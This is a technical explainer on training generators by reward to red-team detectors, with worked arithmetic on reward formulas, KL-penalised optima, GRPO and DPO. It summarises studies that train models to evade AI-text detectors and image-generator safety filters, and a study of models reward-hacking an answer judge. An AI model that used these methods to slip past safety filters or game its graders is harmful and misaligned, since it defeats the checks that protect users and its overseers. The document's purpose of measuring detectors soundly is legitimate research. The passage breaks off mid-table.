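# Generators trained by reward to red-team detectors: what they optimise and how their samples stop being representative

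## Detectors, red-teaming and generators trained by reward

A detector is a program that scores how strongly a piece of content appears to belong to some class, such as text written by a language model, synthetic images, malware or harmful requests. Universities, publishers and moderation teams use detectors to decide what a person should review, so they need to know how often the detectors fail. Red-teaming means deliberately searching for inputs on which a system fails, in order to measure or fix the failures. People can do this by hand, or they can train a second model, the generator, to do it by reinforcement learning. The generator produces samples, the detector scores them, and each sample receives a number called the reward. Training then makes high-reward kinds of sample more common.

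Generators trained this way often make detectors fail at very high rates, but those rates are hard to interpret. The generator is rewarded for the detector's mistakes, and unless someone adds a term for it, the reward does not depend on whether the samples resemble any input the detector will receive in use.

### Scores, thresholds and error rates

A detector returns a number, so someone has to choose the threshold above which content counts as flagged. Suppose a detector with a threshold of 0.8 is tested on 1,000 AI-written essays and 1,000 human ones. It flags 700 of the AI essays (true positives, TP) and misses 300 (false negatives, FN). It flags 50 of the human essays (false positives, FP) and passes 950 (true negatives, TN). *AEyeDE* (2026), a paper on detecting AI-written text, gives the standard formulas for the true positive rate, TP/(TP+FN), here 0.70, and the false positive rate,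 FP/(FP+TN), here 0.05. The evasion rate, the share of AI essays the detector misses, is 0.30.

Most institutions would not tolerate fifty false accusations per thousand honest students, so researchers often fix the false positive rate at 1% and measure the share of AI text the detector still catches. If raising the threshold to 0.95 leaves only 10 of 1,000 human essays flagged, and 400 of 1,000 AI essays still score above it, the true positive rate at 1% false positives is 0.40.

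In practice, a detector's threshold is set using a sample of human texts. In *StealthRL*, Ranganath and Ramesh (2026) trained a generator to rewrite AI text so that detectors miss it. They set each detector's threshold at the 99th percentile of its scores on 15,310 human texts, which leaves about 153 of them above the threshold. They measured the false positive rate on the same texts, so it is 1% by construction. In *Attacking Only Half the Data*, Shill and Nandi (2026) instead set thresholds on half of their human documents and checked them on the other half, where the false positive rates were 1.1% on one corpus and 0.9% on another. These rates apply only to human text of the same kind. When they put the human documents through the same automatic alterations as the AI documents, the worst combination of detector and alteration flagged 98% of the human documents in the first corpus and all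 of them in the second.

The other common measure, AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), needs no threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen AI text scores higher than a randomly chosen human text. For example, if three human texts score 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 and two AI texts score 0.4 and 0.7, the AI text scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random guessing gives 0.5.

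A detector can have an excellent AUROC and still be useless at the threshold people use. Suppose 95 of 100 human texts score 0.2, the other five score 0.9, and every AI text scores 0.8. The AUROC is 0.95. But to flag no more than one human text, the threshold has to be above 0.9, so the detector would miss every AI text.

Milder versions of this appear in real measurements. Shill and Nandi tested Binoculars, a detector that compares two language models' scores for a text, before and after a program paraphrased the AI documents. Its AUROC rose from 0.854 to 0.935, but its true positive rate at 1% false positives fell from 0.74 to 0.68. In Ranganath and Ramesh's experiment, a classifier built on the RoBERTa language model still had an AUROC of 0.691 against the generator's rewrites but caught only 0.2% of them.

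An AUROC below 0.5 means that the detector ranks the two classes in the wrong order. Binoculars fell to 0.055 on the rewrites, so the rewritten AI texts almost always scored as more human than the human texts. This is nearly perfect separation with the order reversed, although Ranganath and Ramesh describe it as close to random chance, which would be 0.5. Their average over four detectors, 0.432, is close to chance only because it combines two reversed detectors with two that still rank mostly correctly. Samples that so consistently score as more human than human writing are a hint that the generator is producing odd text.

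### Where the test samples come from

The oldest source is a fixed set of samples, collected once. Perrone and Romano (2026), in *ARB*, built a set of 23,400 texts, of which people wrote 1,800 and four language models generated or rewrote the other 21,600. Every detector is tested on the same samples, so results are comparable, and anyone can repeat the test. But a fixed set becomes outdated because, as Bao, Guo and colleagues (2026) point out in *SPARED*, its fakes are only as hard as the detector that existed when it was built.

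A tester can target a particular detector by running a search for each sample. The search starts from a text or image, tries variants and keeps the one the detector scores lowest. Ranganath and Ramesh included a small search of this type among their comparisons, with four candidate rewrites per text. Averaged over four detectors, the true positive rate at 1% false positives was 0.450 on the original AI texts, 0.284 after one ordinary paraphrase and 0.217 after the search. Search adapts to whatever detector is being tested, but the tester must repeat the full search for every sample.

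A trained generator needs many thousands of detector scores during training, but afterwards it turns each new input into a test sample in one pass, without consulting the detector. Ranganath and Ramesh's trained generator brought the same average down to 0.024 with a single output per text, with a visible loss of meaning and fluency. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAI's use of the approach at a much larger scale to test language models.

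Whether the up-front cost is worth paying is a matter of arithmetic, and Awad, Elhady and colleagues (2026), in *Tricking Synthetic Image Detectors with Amortized Generative Attacks*, did the sum for images. ("Amortized" is the accountant's word for spreading a one-time cost over many uses.) Their generator follows the detector's gradients, where a reward-trained generator would see only scores, but the economics are the same. Training took under 2.5 hours on average, and after that each image took 13 milliseconds. The number of images at which training pays for itself is

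N = training time / (search time per image − generator time per image),

rounded up. Against a slow detector called D³, training took about 9,580 seconds and one of the search methods needed 15.78 seconds per image, so the generator was ahead after 608 images. Against GramNet, a light detector on which the same search took 0.37 seconds, it needed 7,956.

The formula doesn't account for a trained generator being fitted to the detector it trained against. Awad and colleagues tested fakes on detectors that had played no part in making them. The detection rate was 90% for untouched fakes, 68% for fakes from their trained generator, and 46% and 51% for fakes from two search methods. A tester who cares about several detectors may have to repeat the training several times.

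### One training step

Ranganath and Ramesh used a typical training loop. The generator, a language model with four billion parameters, rewrites AI-written text. At each step, it produces eight different rewrites of one text. Two detectors score each rewrite, and a third model scores how close it stays to the original in meaning. A formula combines these scores into one reward per rewrite. The algorithm then compares the eight rewrites and adjusts the generator's parameters to make the higher-reward ones more likely and the lower-reward ones less likely.

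Each rewrite's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. If four rewrites earn 0.2, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.6, the mean is 0.35 and the standard deviation is 0.15, so the advantages are −1, −0.33, −0.33 and +1.67. The update raises the probability of the last rewrite and lowers the probabilities of the other three.

Only a rewrite's score relative to the other seven counts, so training reinforces the best of eight poor rewrites and penalises some rewrites even when all eight are fine. Three passes through 10,000 texts produce about 240,000 scored rewrites, and small preferences add up. A KL penalty slows the change by penalising divergence from the model as it was before training.

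Ranganath and Ramesh used human-written samples to set the evaluation thresholds, but they trained the generator only on AI texts and the scores of two detectors. Anything it learns about sounding human therefore comes from those scores.

### The comparison with adversarial networks

The arrangement resembles a generative adversarial network (GAN), a 2014 method for teaching a model to produce realistic images. A GAN has a generator and a discriminator, a network D that estimates the probability that an image is real. Training alternates between the two. The discriminator is updated for one or more steps to better tell real images from generated ones, then the generator is updated for one step to raise D's output on its own images. Training a generator against a finished detector amounts to repeating the generator's step many times without updating the discriminator.

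The missing turn matters a great deal, and the mathematics shows why. Barnett (2018), in *Convergence Problems with Generative Adversarial Networks (GANs)*, sets out the theory. For a given generator the best discriminator is

D*(x) = p_real(x) / (p_real(x) + p_gen(x)),

where the two p's are the probabilities of image x among real images and among generated ones. If the generator piles its output onto one image until that image is 99 times as common as among real images, D* there drops to 0.01 and the trick stops paying. In the idealised game the only resting point is the one where the generated distribution equals the real one. So the pressure toward realism comes from the discriminator's response.

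Barnett proves that, when the discriminator D is held fixed, the best generator sends every input to an output on which D is highest. If a single image has the highest score, the ideal generator produces only that image, whether or not it looks like a photograph. The proof assumes that D is continuous, that the space of images is bounded and that the generator can be any function. No real training run reaches this optimum, partly because of penalties like the one above, but the proof shows the direction in which the unpenalised reward pushes the generator.

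Ian Goodfellow's *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) describes the generator in a generative adversarial network (GAN) as learning by "a strange kind of reinforcement learning", because the generator sees the gradients of its reward and the reward changes as the discriminator learns. Neither is true of a generator trained against a frozen detector that returns only scores. *Connecting Generative Adversarial Networks and Actor-Critic Methods* (Pfau and Vinyals, 2016) shows that a GAN matches actor-critic reinforcement learning in an environment where the actor cannot affect the reward, whereas a generator trained on a detector's score affects its reward with every sample.

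Some systems also update the detector, but only between rounds of training the generator. Bao and colleagues train an image editor against a frozen detector, retrain the detector on the edited images, then freeze it again and repeat. They freeze the detector because the editor needs a stable reward during each training run, so the problem of a fixed detector remains within each round.

### Valid, realistic, representative

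Three words describe what a tester wants from the samples, and it is easy to have one without the others.

A sample is valid if it belongs to the class the detector is meant to flag. Suppose a generator is meant to edit photographs so that a detector of edited images misses the edit, but it returns a photograph essentially unchanged. The detector is right to label this photograph real, so the test should not count it as a detector failure. Bao and colleagues guard against this mistake by giving their editor no reward unless a separate model confirms that the requested edit took place. Ranganath and Ramesh use "valid" for a much weaker check, which requires only that a rewrite has at least ten words and is no more than three times the original's length, so a page of gibberish could pass.

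A sample is realistic if a person would accept it as ordinary content of its kind. A machine-written product review with half its sentences scrambled is valid because it is still machine-written, but no shopper would take it for a review and few people would post it.

Representativeness is a property of a set of samples. Chasalow and Levy (2021), in *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning*, trace the word's many senses to the idea of one thing standing for another, without fixing what that other thing is. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard (2022), in *Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems*, separate two senses that testers often confuse: a sample may cover every kind of case, or it may match the proportions of a target population. The human texts in *ARB* are 600 news articles, 600 stories and 600 web pages, which cover three genres but don't match the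 mix at any particular institution. An evasion rate meant as a forecast needs the second kind of representativeness, with samples distributed like those the detector will meet in a stated use.

A claim that a set of samples is representative is incomplete unless it names the use, because the use can change the answer completely. Perrone and Romano ran two strong detectors at a 1% false positive rate. The detectors caught 91% and 94% of texts that a language model had written outright, but 31% and 15% of texts that a person had written and a language model had rewritten. A website worried about wholly machine-written articles should look at the first pair of numbers, while the second pair applies to a university whose students draft essays themselves and then ask a chatbot to polish them. The university has to decide first whether it wants polished essays flagged. *'Your AI Text is not Mine'*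 (2026) similarly argues that the labels depend on the aim, since a detector meant to find any AI involvement has different positives from one meant to find only heavy use. Even a sample's validity, which looks like a plain fact about it, depends on the stated use here.

Drift is the movement of a generator's output away from valid, realistic or representative samples during reward training, and it takes four main forms. Quality can fall, so that an essay evades the detector but is too poor for an editor to accept. Samples can leave the target class, as when a generator meant to edit a photograph returns it unedited. The generator can collapse onto a few patterns, so that ten thousand samples may test little more than a dozen would. It can also exploit the quirks of the one detector in its reward. Awad and colleagues found that the detector RINE still caught 96% of images from generators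 trained against another detector, GramNet, while GramNet caught only 6% of images from generators trained against RINE.

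## What the reward pays for

Most published reward formulas start with the detector's score inverted, so that a lower score gives a higher reward. They differ in what they add to the inverted score.

### The detector's score alone

Write y for a sample and D(y) for the detector's score, on a scale from 0 to 1. The simplest reward is

r(y) = 1 − D(y).

A rewrite that the detector scores at 0.9 gets a reward of 0.1, and one that it scores at 0.2 gets 0.8. If the detector scores a page of random words at 0.05, that page gets 0.95.

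A designer can combine several detectors by averaging their scores. Ranganath and Ramesh gave a weight of 0.6 to the RoBERTa classifier and 0.4 to Fast-DetectGPT, a detector that works from a language model's word probabilities. With an average, a low score on one detector can offset a high score on the other. If the reward is one minus this average, a rewrite that scores 0.10 on RoBERTa and 0.90 on Fast-DetectGPT gets 0.58, while a rewrite that scores 0.50 on both gets 0.50. The first gets the higher reward even though Fast-DetectGPT would almost certainly flag it. A tester who wants samples that both detectors miss could instead subtract the higher of the two scores from one, which would give the rewrites rewards of 0.10 and 0.50.

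None of these formulas contains the threshold. If the threshold is 0.8, texts that score 0.75 and 0.05 both evade the detector, but the first earns a reward of 0.25 and the second earns 0.95. Training therefore keeps pushing scores down long after the samples evade the detector, which may be why Ranganath and Ramesh's rewrites scored as more human than human writing on two of their four detectors.

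A reward of 1 for any sample below the threshold and 0 for the rest would remove that push, but it causes a problem at the start of training. If the detector flags all eight rewrites in a group, they all get 0, no rewrite has an advantage over the others, and the generator learns nothing from that step.

### Adding a term for meaning

To keep the generator from abandoning the original text, designers add a term for fidelity:

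r = α·evasion + b·similarity.

Evasion is 1 − D(y), where D(y) is the detector's score for the rewrite y. Similarity is usually the cosine similarity between embeddings of the original and the rewrite. Ranganath and Ramesh set the evasion weight α to 1.0 and the similarity weight b to 0.1 because they wanted evasion to dominate.

For example, a rewrite that keeps the sense of the original, with a similarity of 0.95 and a detector score of 0.60, gets a reward of 0.40 + 0.095, or about 0.50. Another rewrite drops half the argument, so its similarity is only 0.70, but its detector score is 0.45 and its reward is 0.55 + 0.07, or 0.62. The loss of meaning lowers the reward by 0.025, while the lower detector score raises it by 0.15. At these weights, losing all similarity would lower the reward by at most 0.1, which a 0.1 drop in the detector score would offset.

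The stated weights can also mislead. Ranganath and Ramesh rescale the evasion term before weighting it. They convert each value to the number of standard deviations from the running average and cap it at 3 in either direction. If the standard deviation is 0.2, a drop of just 0.02 in the detector's score adds 0.1 to the reward, which is enough to offset a total loss of similarity. The fidelity term is then five times weaker than b = 0.1 suggests.

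Their small sweep of weights doesn't show that raising b, the obvious remedy, works. Average similarity was 0.978 with b at 0, 0.970 at 0.1 and 0.968 at 0.3, and the run that rewarded only similarity ended lowest, at 0.964. These differences are small and in the opposite order to what raising b should produce, so they look like noise, or like a similarity score that was already near its ceiling.

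Summed rewards have the same weakness outside detector testing. *What Broke & Why* (2026), an account of training a language model that uses tools, describes a reward with one term for correctness and four for good working habits, such as not repeating steps. The reward for habits is often easier to earn than the reward for correctness, so a model can increase its total by improving its habits while its correctness declines.

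### Sums and products

The alternative is to multiply:

r = evasion × similarity.

Suppose a generator produces three rewrites of one AI-written essay. Rewrite A is a fair paraphrase that lowers the detector's score somewhat. Rewrite B is garbled, and the detector misses it completely. Rewrite C is almost a copy of the original.

| Rewrite | Evasion | Similarity | Sum, b = 0.1 | Sum, b = 1 | Product |
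|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, fair paraphrase | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.66 | 1.20 | 0.36 |
| B, garbled | 1.0 | 0.3 | 1.03 | 1.30 | 0.30 |
| C, near copy | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.20 | 1.10 | 0.10 |

The garbled text scores highest under both sums, and the paraphrase scores highest under the product. No choice of b makes the paraphrase win under the sum here. The paraphrase (A) beats the garbled text (B) only if b is above 1.33, but the near copy (C) already beats the paraphrase once b is above 1.25. As b rises, the top sample therefore changes directly from the garbled text to the near copy. Unlike a sum, which tends to favour samples that are extreme on one term, a product favours samples that do reasonably well on both.

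*How to Train your Quadrotor* (2020), a paper on training flight controllers, proposed multiplying the scores for different objectives so that a good score on one can't make up for a bad score on another. On several standard simulated control tasks, multiplying the scores worked as well as adding them, or better, with much less variation in the results.

If A, B and C were the whole group in a training step, their advantages under the product would be +0.96, +0.42 and −1.38. Training would still make the garbled rewrite more likely, because the near copy scored even lower.

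A reward that multiplies its terms is also only as strict as the measurements in it. Multiplying the similarity term by a larger constant changes nothing, since it scales the reward of every sample in the group by the same factor. The penalty for losing meaning depends on how far the similarity score falls, which may not be far. In Ranganath and Ramesh's results, an ordinary paraphrase had an average similarity of 0.974, while the trained generator's rewrites, which lost far more of the meaning, still averaged 0.901. Multiplying by similarity would have reduced their reward by less than 8% relative to the ordinary paraphrase.

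When a reward multiplies several terms, one term near zero brings the whole reward near zero whatever the others are, which gives training little signal to learn from. Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024) ran into this problem in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, when they trained a model to write test prompts for OpenAI's chatbots. Their reward multiplies terms for success, closeness to an example prompt, difference from earlier prompts, and length. They rescaled the length term to run from 0.5 to 1 so that it couldn't bring the whole reward near zero.

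Their experiment also happens to compare the two designs. For tests of harmful content, the success term was the average of two graders, a general moderation model and a grader that checked whether the reply met the specific goal of that test. A prompt that fully satisfies the moderation model and ignores the goal gets 0.5 from that average, more than a prompt that scores 0.4 on each. The generator mostly learned to satisfy the moderation model. Its prompts succeeded 79% to 89% of the time according to that model, depending on the variant, but 3% to 15% of the time according to the goal-specific grader. Multiplying the success term by the rest of the reward couldn't correct this, because the trade-off happened within the success term.

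### Hard but solvable samples

All these formulas give the highest marks to samples that the detector misses completely. Someone who wants material for training a better detector may prefer samples that it catches occasionally. Yang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Self-Play*, built a reward for that purpose. Their generator answers questions about a document and includes claims that the document doesn't support, and their detector tries to find them. The detector gives a slightly different verdict each time it runs, so they run it ten times on each answer and record a, the share of runs that catch the problem. The reward is

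r = 0 if a = 0, and r = 1 − a otherwise.

An answer that the detector catches every time earns 0, one that it catches five times earns 0.5, and one that it catches once earns 0.9. An answer that it never catches also earns 0.

The cliff between one catch and none makes the reward depend partly on luck. If each run independently catches the problem with probability p, the average reward works out to

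(1 − p) − (1 − p)¹⁰.

The average reward is highest, at about 0.70, when p is about 0.23. An answer with p = 0.01 averages 0.09, because all ten runs usually miss it. The formula therefore steers the generator toward answers that the detector catches roughly one time in four or five.

This reward gives no value to samples that the detector misses every time. That makes sense for producing training material, since a detector can learn little from problems it never solves, but it is a strange choice for a test because those samples are the detector's worst failures.

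The formula also does not depend on whether the answer contains an unsupported claim. An accurate answer that the detector wrongly flags in one run out of ten receives 0.9, the highest possible reward. Yang and colleagues therefore add a gate that rewards only answers that separate checks find to be unsupported.

### The detector under test and the classifier as judge

When the detector is the system being tested, its errors are what the tester is looking for. Much red-teaming work also trains a generator on a classifier's score, but to test a different system. In the loop that *Active Attacks* (2025) describes, a language model writes a prompt, a chatbot replies, and a toxicity classifier scores the reply, which gives the language model its reward. The chatbot is the system under test, and the classifier is used to decide whether the test succeeded. If the classifier mistakes a harmless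 reply for a toxic one, the generator is rewarded and the tester records a chatbot failure that never happened.

Suppose a chatbot gives toxic replies to 20 of 1,000 prompts. The classifier flags 18 of them, but it also flags 49 (5%) of the 980 harmless replies. The tester therefore counts 67 successes, of which only 18 are real. Training then reinforces the prompts behind the 49 false alarms just as strongly as those behind the 18 real successes.

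In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) studied how a model in training finds worthless answers that a judge wrongly accepts. They trained a small language model on mathematics problems, and its only reward came from a judge, another model that compared each answer with the correct one. They measured how often each of seven judges accepted 14 kinds of worthless answer, and how often the language model produced each kind before training. They call the product of the two rates exposure.

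Suppose the model produces one kind of worthless answer 4% of the time and the judge accepts it 60% of the time. With 256 answers per training step, that kind earns about six rewards a step. A second kind, which the model produces only 0.3% of the time but the judge accepts 95% of the time, earns fewer than one. By this reasoning, the model should take up the first kind even though the judge accepts the second at a higher rate. In the main experiment, the model took up a worthless pattern in 12 of 36 runs. The first pattern it took up had the highest exposure in all 12 of those runs, but the highest acceptance rate in only six.

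Accuracy on ordinary answers was a poor predictor of which judge would resist exploitation. Lyu and colleagues compared a judge with a fine-tuned version of it on the harder problems. The fine-tuned judge was more accurate (0.979 against 0.933), but the model exploited it in all three runs and the original in one.

A large caveat is that the untrained model almost never produced these patterns (19 times in 174,760 answers), so Lyu and colleagues planted them in its training data at chosen rates. Without planting, the model learned none of the patterns within 300 steps. The experiment therefore shows which flaw the model learns first once it sometimes produces it, but gives less evidence about how often it would do so unaided. The same arithmetic should apply to a detector under test, so the weakness that a generator finds first need not be the detector's worst.

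*Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) tested a variant in which the model under attack also graded whether the attack had worked, which further blurs the roles of target and grader. An input that confuses such a model as a target might also confuse it as a grader, and the reward doesn't distinguish a successful attack from a grading error. Beutel and colleagues similarly warn that a high success rate in their own work may reflect a weak grader. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that a trained attacker got a high score by exploiting a known bias of language models, so the score was not evidence about the defence it was supposed to test.

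A test of a detector often needs a judge as well. If the task is to write toxic comments that a forum's filter misses, something has to confirm that the comments are toxic. Call the judge's score J(y). A natural reward is then

r(y) = J(y) × (1 − D(y)).

The judge can spoil this test in two ways. If it labels a harmless comment toxic and the filter rightly lets the comment through, the generator gets full reward for a failure that didn't occur. If the judge and the filter miss the same toxic comments, the generator gets no reward for producing them, and the test misses these failures. It helps if the judge works differently from the filter, but a program that recognised toxic comments reliably would usually already be in use as the filter.

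### GenBreak

*GenBreak* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) includes both a set of detectors under test and a separate judge. It trained a language model with about one billion parameters to write prompts that test image generators with safety filters. These filters are the detectors under test. Two text classifiers read the prompt and an image checker examines the picture, and the attempt fails if any of them flags it. The judge measures how harmful the picture is by averaging the scores of two or three other image classifiers, depending on the type of harm.

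Earlier methods tended to do only half of the task. On Stable Diffusion 2.1, an open image generator, a model that Wang and colleagues trained only to produce violent images had an average harm score of 0.986 out of 1, but almost none of its harmful images got past the filters. A method called ART, which aims for prompts that look innocent, averaged 0.081, so most of its images were harmless.

Leaving out several terms for variety, the GenBreak reward is

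r = λ₁·T + λ₂·T·[passes the filters] + λ₃·T·[no listed words].

T is the evaluator's harm score for the picture, the λ's are weights, and each bracket is 1 if its condition holds and 0 if it doesn't. The last term discourages prompts that contain words from a fixed list of explicit terms. Because the brackets are multiplied by T, getting past the filters earns little unless the picture is harmful. With every weight set to 1 for illustration, a harmless picture (T = 0.05) that meets both conditions earns 0.15. A harmful one (T = 0.9) earns 0.9 if it meets neither condition and 2.7 if it meets both. If T and the two brackets were simply added, the harmless picture would earn 2.05, more than the harmful picture that the filters caught.

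The first term gives partial credit for a harmful picture that the filters stop. If the reward were a pure product, those attempts would all score 0, and the generator would have little to learn from early in training, when the filters stop nearly everything. But scoring a blocked picture requires seeing it. Wang and colleagues could do this with open models, and a company could do it with its own service, but an outsider testing a commercial service gets no picture back when the filter blocks it.

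On Stable Diffusion 2.1, 61% of GenBreak's nudity prompts, 90% of its violence prompts and 85% of its hate prompts got past the filters and produced a picture with a harm score above 0.5. No earlier method in the comparison got above 5% for nudity or violence. The highest earlier result for hate was 19%, from the model that Wang and colleagues trained on harmfulness alone.

They then sent prompts, one attempt each, to three commercial services whose filters had not been used in training. The table gives the results for one of them, Leonardo.Ai, in the nudity category, with 100 prompts per method. CRT is an earlier method that rewards harmfulness and variety.

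| Method | Prompts that got through | Average harm score of pictures returned | Got through and harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRT | 2 | 0.099 | 0 |
| ART | 89 | 0.094 | 6 |
| Wang and colleagues | 80 | 0.810 | 70 |

ART got 89 of its 100 prompts past the filter, but most of the resulting pictures were harmless and the filter was right to pass them. Without the judge, ART would look like the most damaging test of the filter. The last column is a better measure than the number of prompts that got through, but it isn't an evasion rate. Calculating that rate would require the number of harmful attempts the filter stopped, which nobody can count from outside when the service returns no picture.

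The advantage of the combined reward depends on having defences to evade. On another service, fal.ai, between 95% and 100% of the prompts for violence and hate got through, whichever method was used to write them. In the hate category there, CRT's prompts produced 90 harmful pictures out of 100, against 75 for GenBreak's.

The weak point in the main results is that the evaluator that supplied the training reward also decided which pictures counted as harmful. If it consistently mistakes some kind of harmless picture for a harmful one, training will push the generator to produce more of them, and the reported success rate will rise. The tests on commercial services used different filters but the same evaluator. A later test on two more services, scored by a model that had no part in training, also favoured the trained generator, so the result is less likely to come mainly from the evaluator's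 mistakes.

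## How training moves the generator toward high-scoring samples

Barnett's proof applies to a generator trained with no constraint on drift. Most reward training includes a KL penalty, which limits drift from the reference model, and the standard form of this penalty has an exact formula for the end point of training. A tester who knows the reward of each kind of output and how often the reference model produces it can therefore calculate how much drift a given penalty allows.

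### The objective and its optimum

Write π(y) for the probability that the generator produces sample y, and π_ref(y) for the reference model's probability of the same sample. Training tries to maximise

E[r(y)] − β·KL(π‖π_ref).

The first term is the average reward of the generator's samples. The KL divergence in the second is

KL(π‖π_ref) = Σ π(y)·log(π(y)/π_ref(y)).

The KL divergence is the average, over the generator's own samples, of the logarithm of how many times more likely each sample is than under the reference model. If a generator drops half of what the reference model produces and doubles the probability of the rest, the divergence is log 2, or about 0.69 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). The divergence is multiplied by a weight β and subtracted from the reward, so at β = 0.1, each nat cancels 0.1 of reward.

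To find the best generator, define a new distribution

π*(y) = π_ref(y)·exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is the sum of π_ref(y)·exp(r(y)/β) over all samples and makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

r(y) = β·log(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β·log Z.

Putting this into the objective cancels the π_ref terms and leaves

β·log Z − β·KL(π‖π*).

The first part doesn't depend on the generator. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the best generator is π*. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives a version of this derivation and credits the result to earlier work.

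*GARDO* (2025), a paper on training image generators, restates the optimum as a ratio between two samples:

π*(y₁)/π*(y₂) = [π_ref(y₁)/π_ref(y₂)]·exp((r(y₁) − r(y₂))/β).

Only the difference in reward between samples matters, and its effect grows exponentially as β shrinks. Samples that the reference model produces very rarely can become common, but those it never produces stay at zero probability.

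### Three kinds of output

Suppose a reference model produces three kinds of output. Ordinary outputs, which the detector nearly always flags, make up 90% and earn a reward of 0.05. Realistic outputs that evade the detector make up 9.99% and earn 0.6. The remaining 0.01% are nonsense, which the detector scores as entirely human, so they earn 1.0.

At β = 0.1, the formula multiplies the three probabilities by e^0.5, e^6 and e^10, giving 1.48, 40.3 and 2.2. Dividing each by their sum, about 44, gives shares of 3%, 92% and 5%. The table gives the optimum at three values of β.

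| | Reference model | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90% | 84% | 3% | 0% |
| Realistic and evasive | 9.99% | 16% | 92% | 25% |
| Nonsense | 0.01% | 0.02% | 5% | 75% |
| Average reward | 0.11 | 0.14 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| KL divergence (nats) | 0 | 0.02 | 2.2 | 6.9 |

The average reward rises throughout, but the share of useful samples peaks and then falls sharply. Someone who looked only at the reward would think the last generator was the best.

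As β falls, the share of any kind of output grows while its reward is above the current average and shrinks once the average is higher. Realistic evasive outputs have a reward of 0.6, so their share peaks when the average reward reaches 0.6, at a β of almost exactly 0.1. As β falls further, only the share of nonsense grows, and below a β of about 0.058 nonsense makes up more than half of the output.

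A tester is unlikely to foresee this by reading samples from the reference model, since 1,000 samples would have a 90% chance of containing no nonsense. A small search is much safer than training here because it can only pick from the reference model's samples. A search that keeps the best of four candidates returns nonsense about four times in 10,000.

The shape of the reward matters as much as β. With an all-or-nothing reward for getting below the threshold, realistic and nonsensical evasive outputs would be rewarded equally, so one in 1,000 evasive samples would still be nonsense, whatever the value of β.

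### Direct preference optimisation and GRPO

Z is a sum over every possible text, so no one can compute it for a language model. Training algorithms instead use samples to approach the optimum.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, uses the formula backwards. If a generator is the optimum for some reward, then the difference in reward between two outputs is

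β·log(π(y₁)/π_ref(y₁)) − β·log(π(y₂)/π_ref(y₂)).

Any generator's probabilities therefore imply a reward. DPO starts from pairs of outputs, with one output in each pair labelled as preferred. It assumes that y₁ is preferred to y₂ with probability σ(r(y₁) − r(y₂)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), and adjusts the generator until its implied rewards agree with the labels. The pairs are collected beforehand, so training needs no new samples or scores.

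Here β determines how far the generator must move to fit a label. To agree with a label at 95% confidence, the implied rewards of the two outputs must differ by about 2.9. At β = 5, this requires raising the probability of the preferred output relative to the other by a factor of about 1.8. At β = 0.5 the factor is about 360, and at β = 0.05 it has 26 digits. Training never reaches a factor that large, but it pushes the generator in that direction.

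To use DPO against a detector, a tester generates two outputs for each prompt and labels the one with the more human-looking score as preferred. The label doesn't record the size of the gap, so a pair that the detector scores at 0.50 and 0.51 counts as much as a pair at 0.01 and 0.99. A pair in which both outputs already evade the detector still pushes the generator toward the output with the lower score.

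GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) uses the rewards directly. Ranganath and Ramesh's training step has this form and compares eight rewrites of the same text. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced GRPO to train a language model on mathematics problems. The training compared 64 answers to each question, limited how much any one step could change the model, and subtracted a KL penalty with β set to 0.04.

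An older method, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), trains a second network, about the same size as the generator, to predict the reward, and measures the advantage against that prediction. GRPO uses the group average instead, and the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) lists the memory saved as one of its benefits.

Dividing by the group's standard deviation to get the advantages changes the effective β. If the standard deviation is 0.15, the division multiplies every reward difference by about 6.7. This is roughly equivalent to training on the raw rewards with a β 6.7 times smaller, so 0.04 acts like 0.006. In the example with three kinds of output, that is far into the range where the optimum is nearly all nonsense. Training runs usually stop long before they reach the optimum, which is probably why such small values don't ruin every model.

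Some versions of GRPO have no KL penalty. *Geometric-Mean Policy Optimization* (2025) drops the term "for simplicity and memory saving", since computing it requires keeping a copy of the reference model. With β at zero, training has the same end point as in Barnett's proof, and how far the generator drifts depends on when training stops.

Moving the reference model has a similar effect. *DeepSeekMath* also describes training in rounds, with the current generator becoming the new reference model at the start of each round. If the reward stays the same, each complete round multiplies the probabilities by exp(r/β) again, so two rounds at β = 0.1 end exactly where one round at β = 0.05 would. In the example, the second round would take the useful share from 92% to 25%, even though β is the same in both rounds. *DeepSeekMath* retrains the reward model between rounds, which protects against this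 repeated multiplication, but someone who trains against the same frozen detector in both rounds doesn't have that protection.

### An early test on ten detectors

Nicks, Mitchell and colleagues (2024), in *Language Model Detectors Are Easily Optimized Against*, used DPO to train the seven-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, an open language model, against ten detectors of AI-written text, four of them commercial. The model received the first eight tokens (words or word pieces) of a web page and wrote two continuations. The detector scored both, and the one it scored as more human became the preferred output. The researchers found that using the detectors' scores directly as rewards in general-purpose reinforcement learning worked much worse.

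For each detector they trained three generators, with β at 0.05, 0.5 and 5, on up to 30,000 pairs. They reported the generator with the lowest AUROC among those that stayed within a quality budget, which required a perplexity on human-written web pages no more than 1 above the original model's 8.7. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts a text. At 8.7, the model is on average as unsure of the next token as if it were choosing between 8.7 equally likely ones.

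Against a large detector that OpenAI built on the RoBERTa language model, AUROC fell from 0.84 to 0.63 while perplexity rose only from 8.7 to 9.0. The headline AUROCs for other detectors were often lower. The three values of β were also compared directly for two of the detectors. For the OpenAI detector, GPT-4 judged whether text from the trained generator or the original model was more fluent and coherent.

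| β | GPTZero: AUROC | GPTZero: perplexity | OpenAI detector: AUROC | OpenAI detector: perplexity | OpenAI detector: GPT-4 prefers trained generator |
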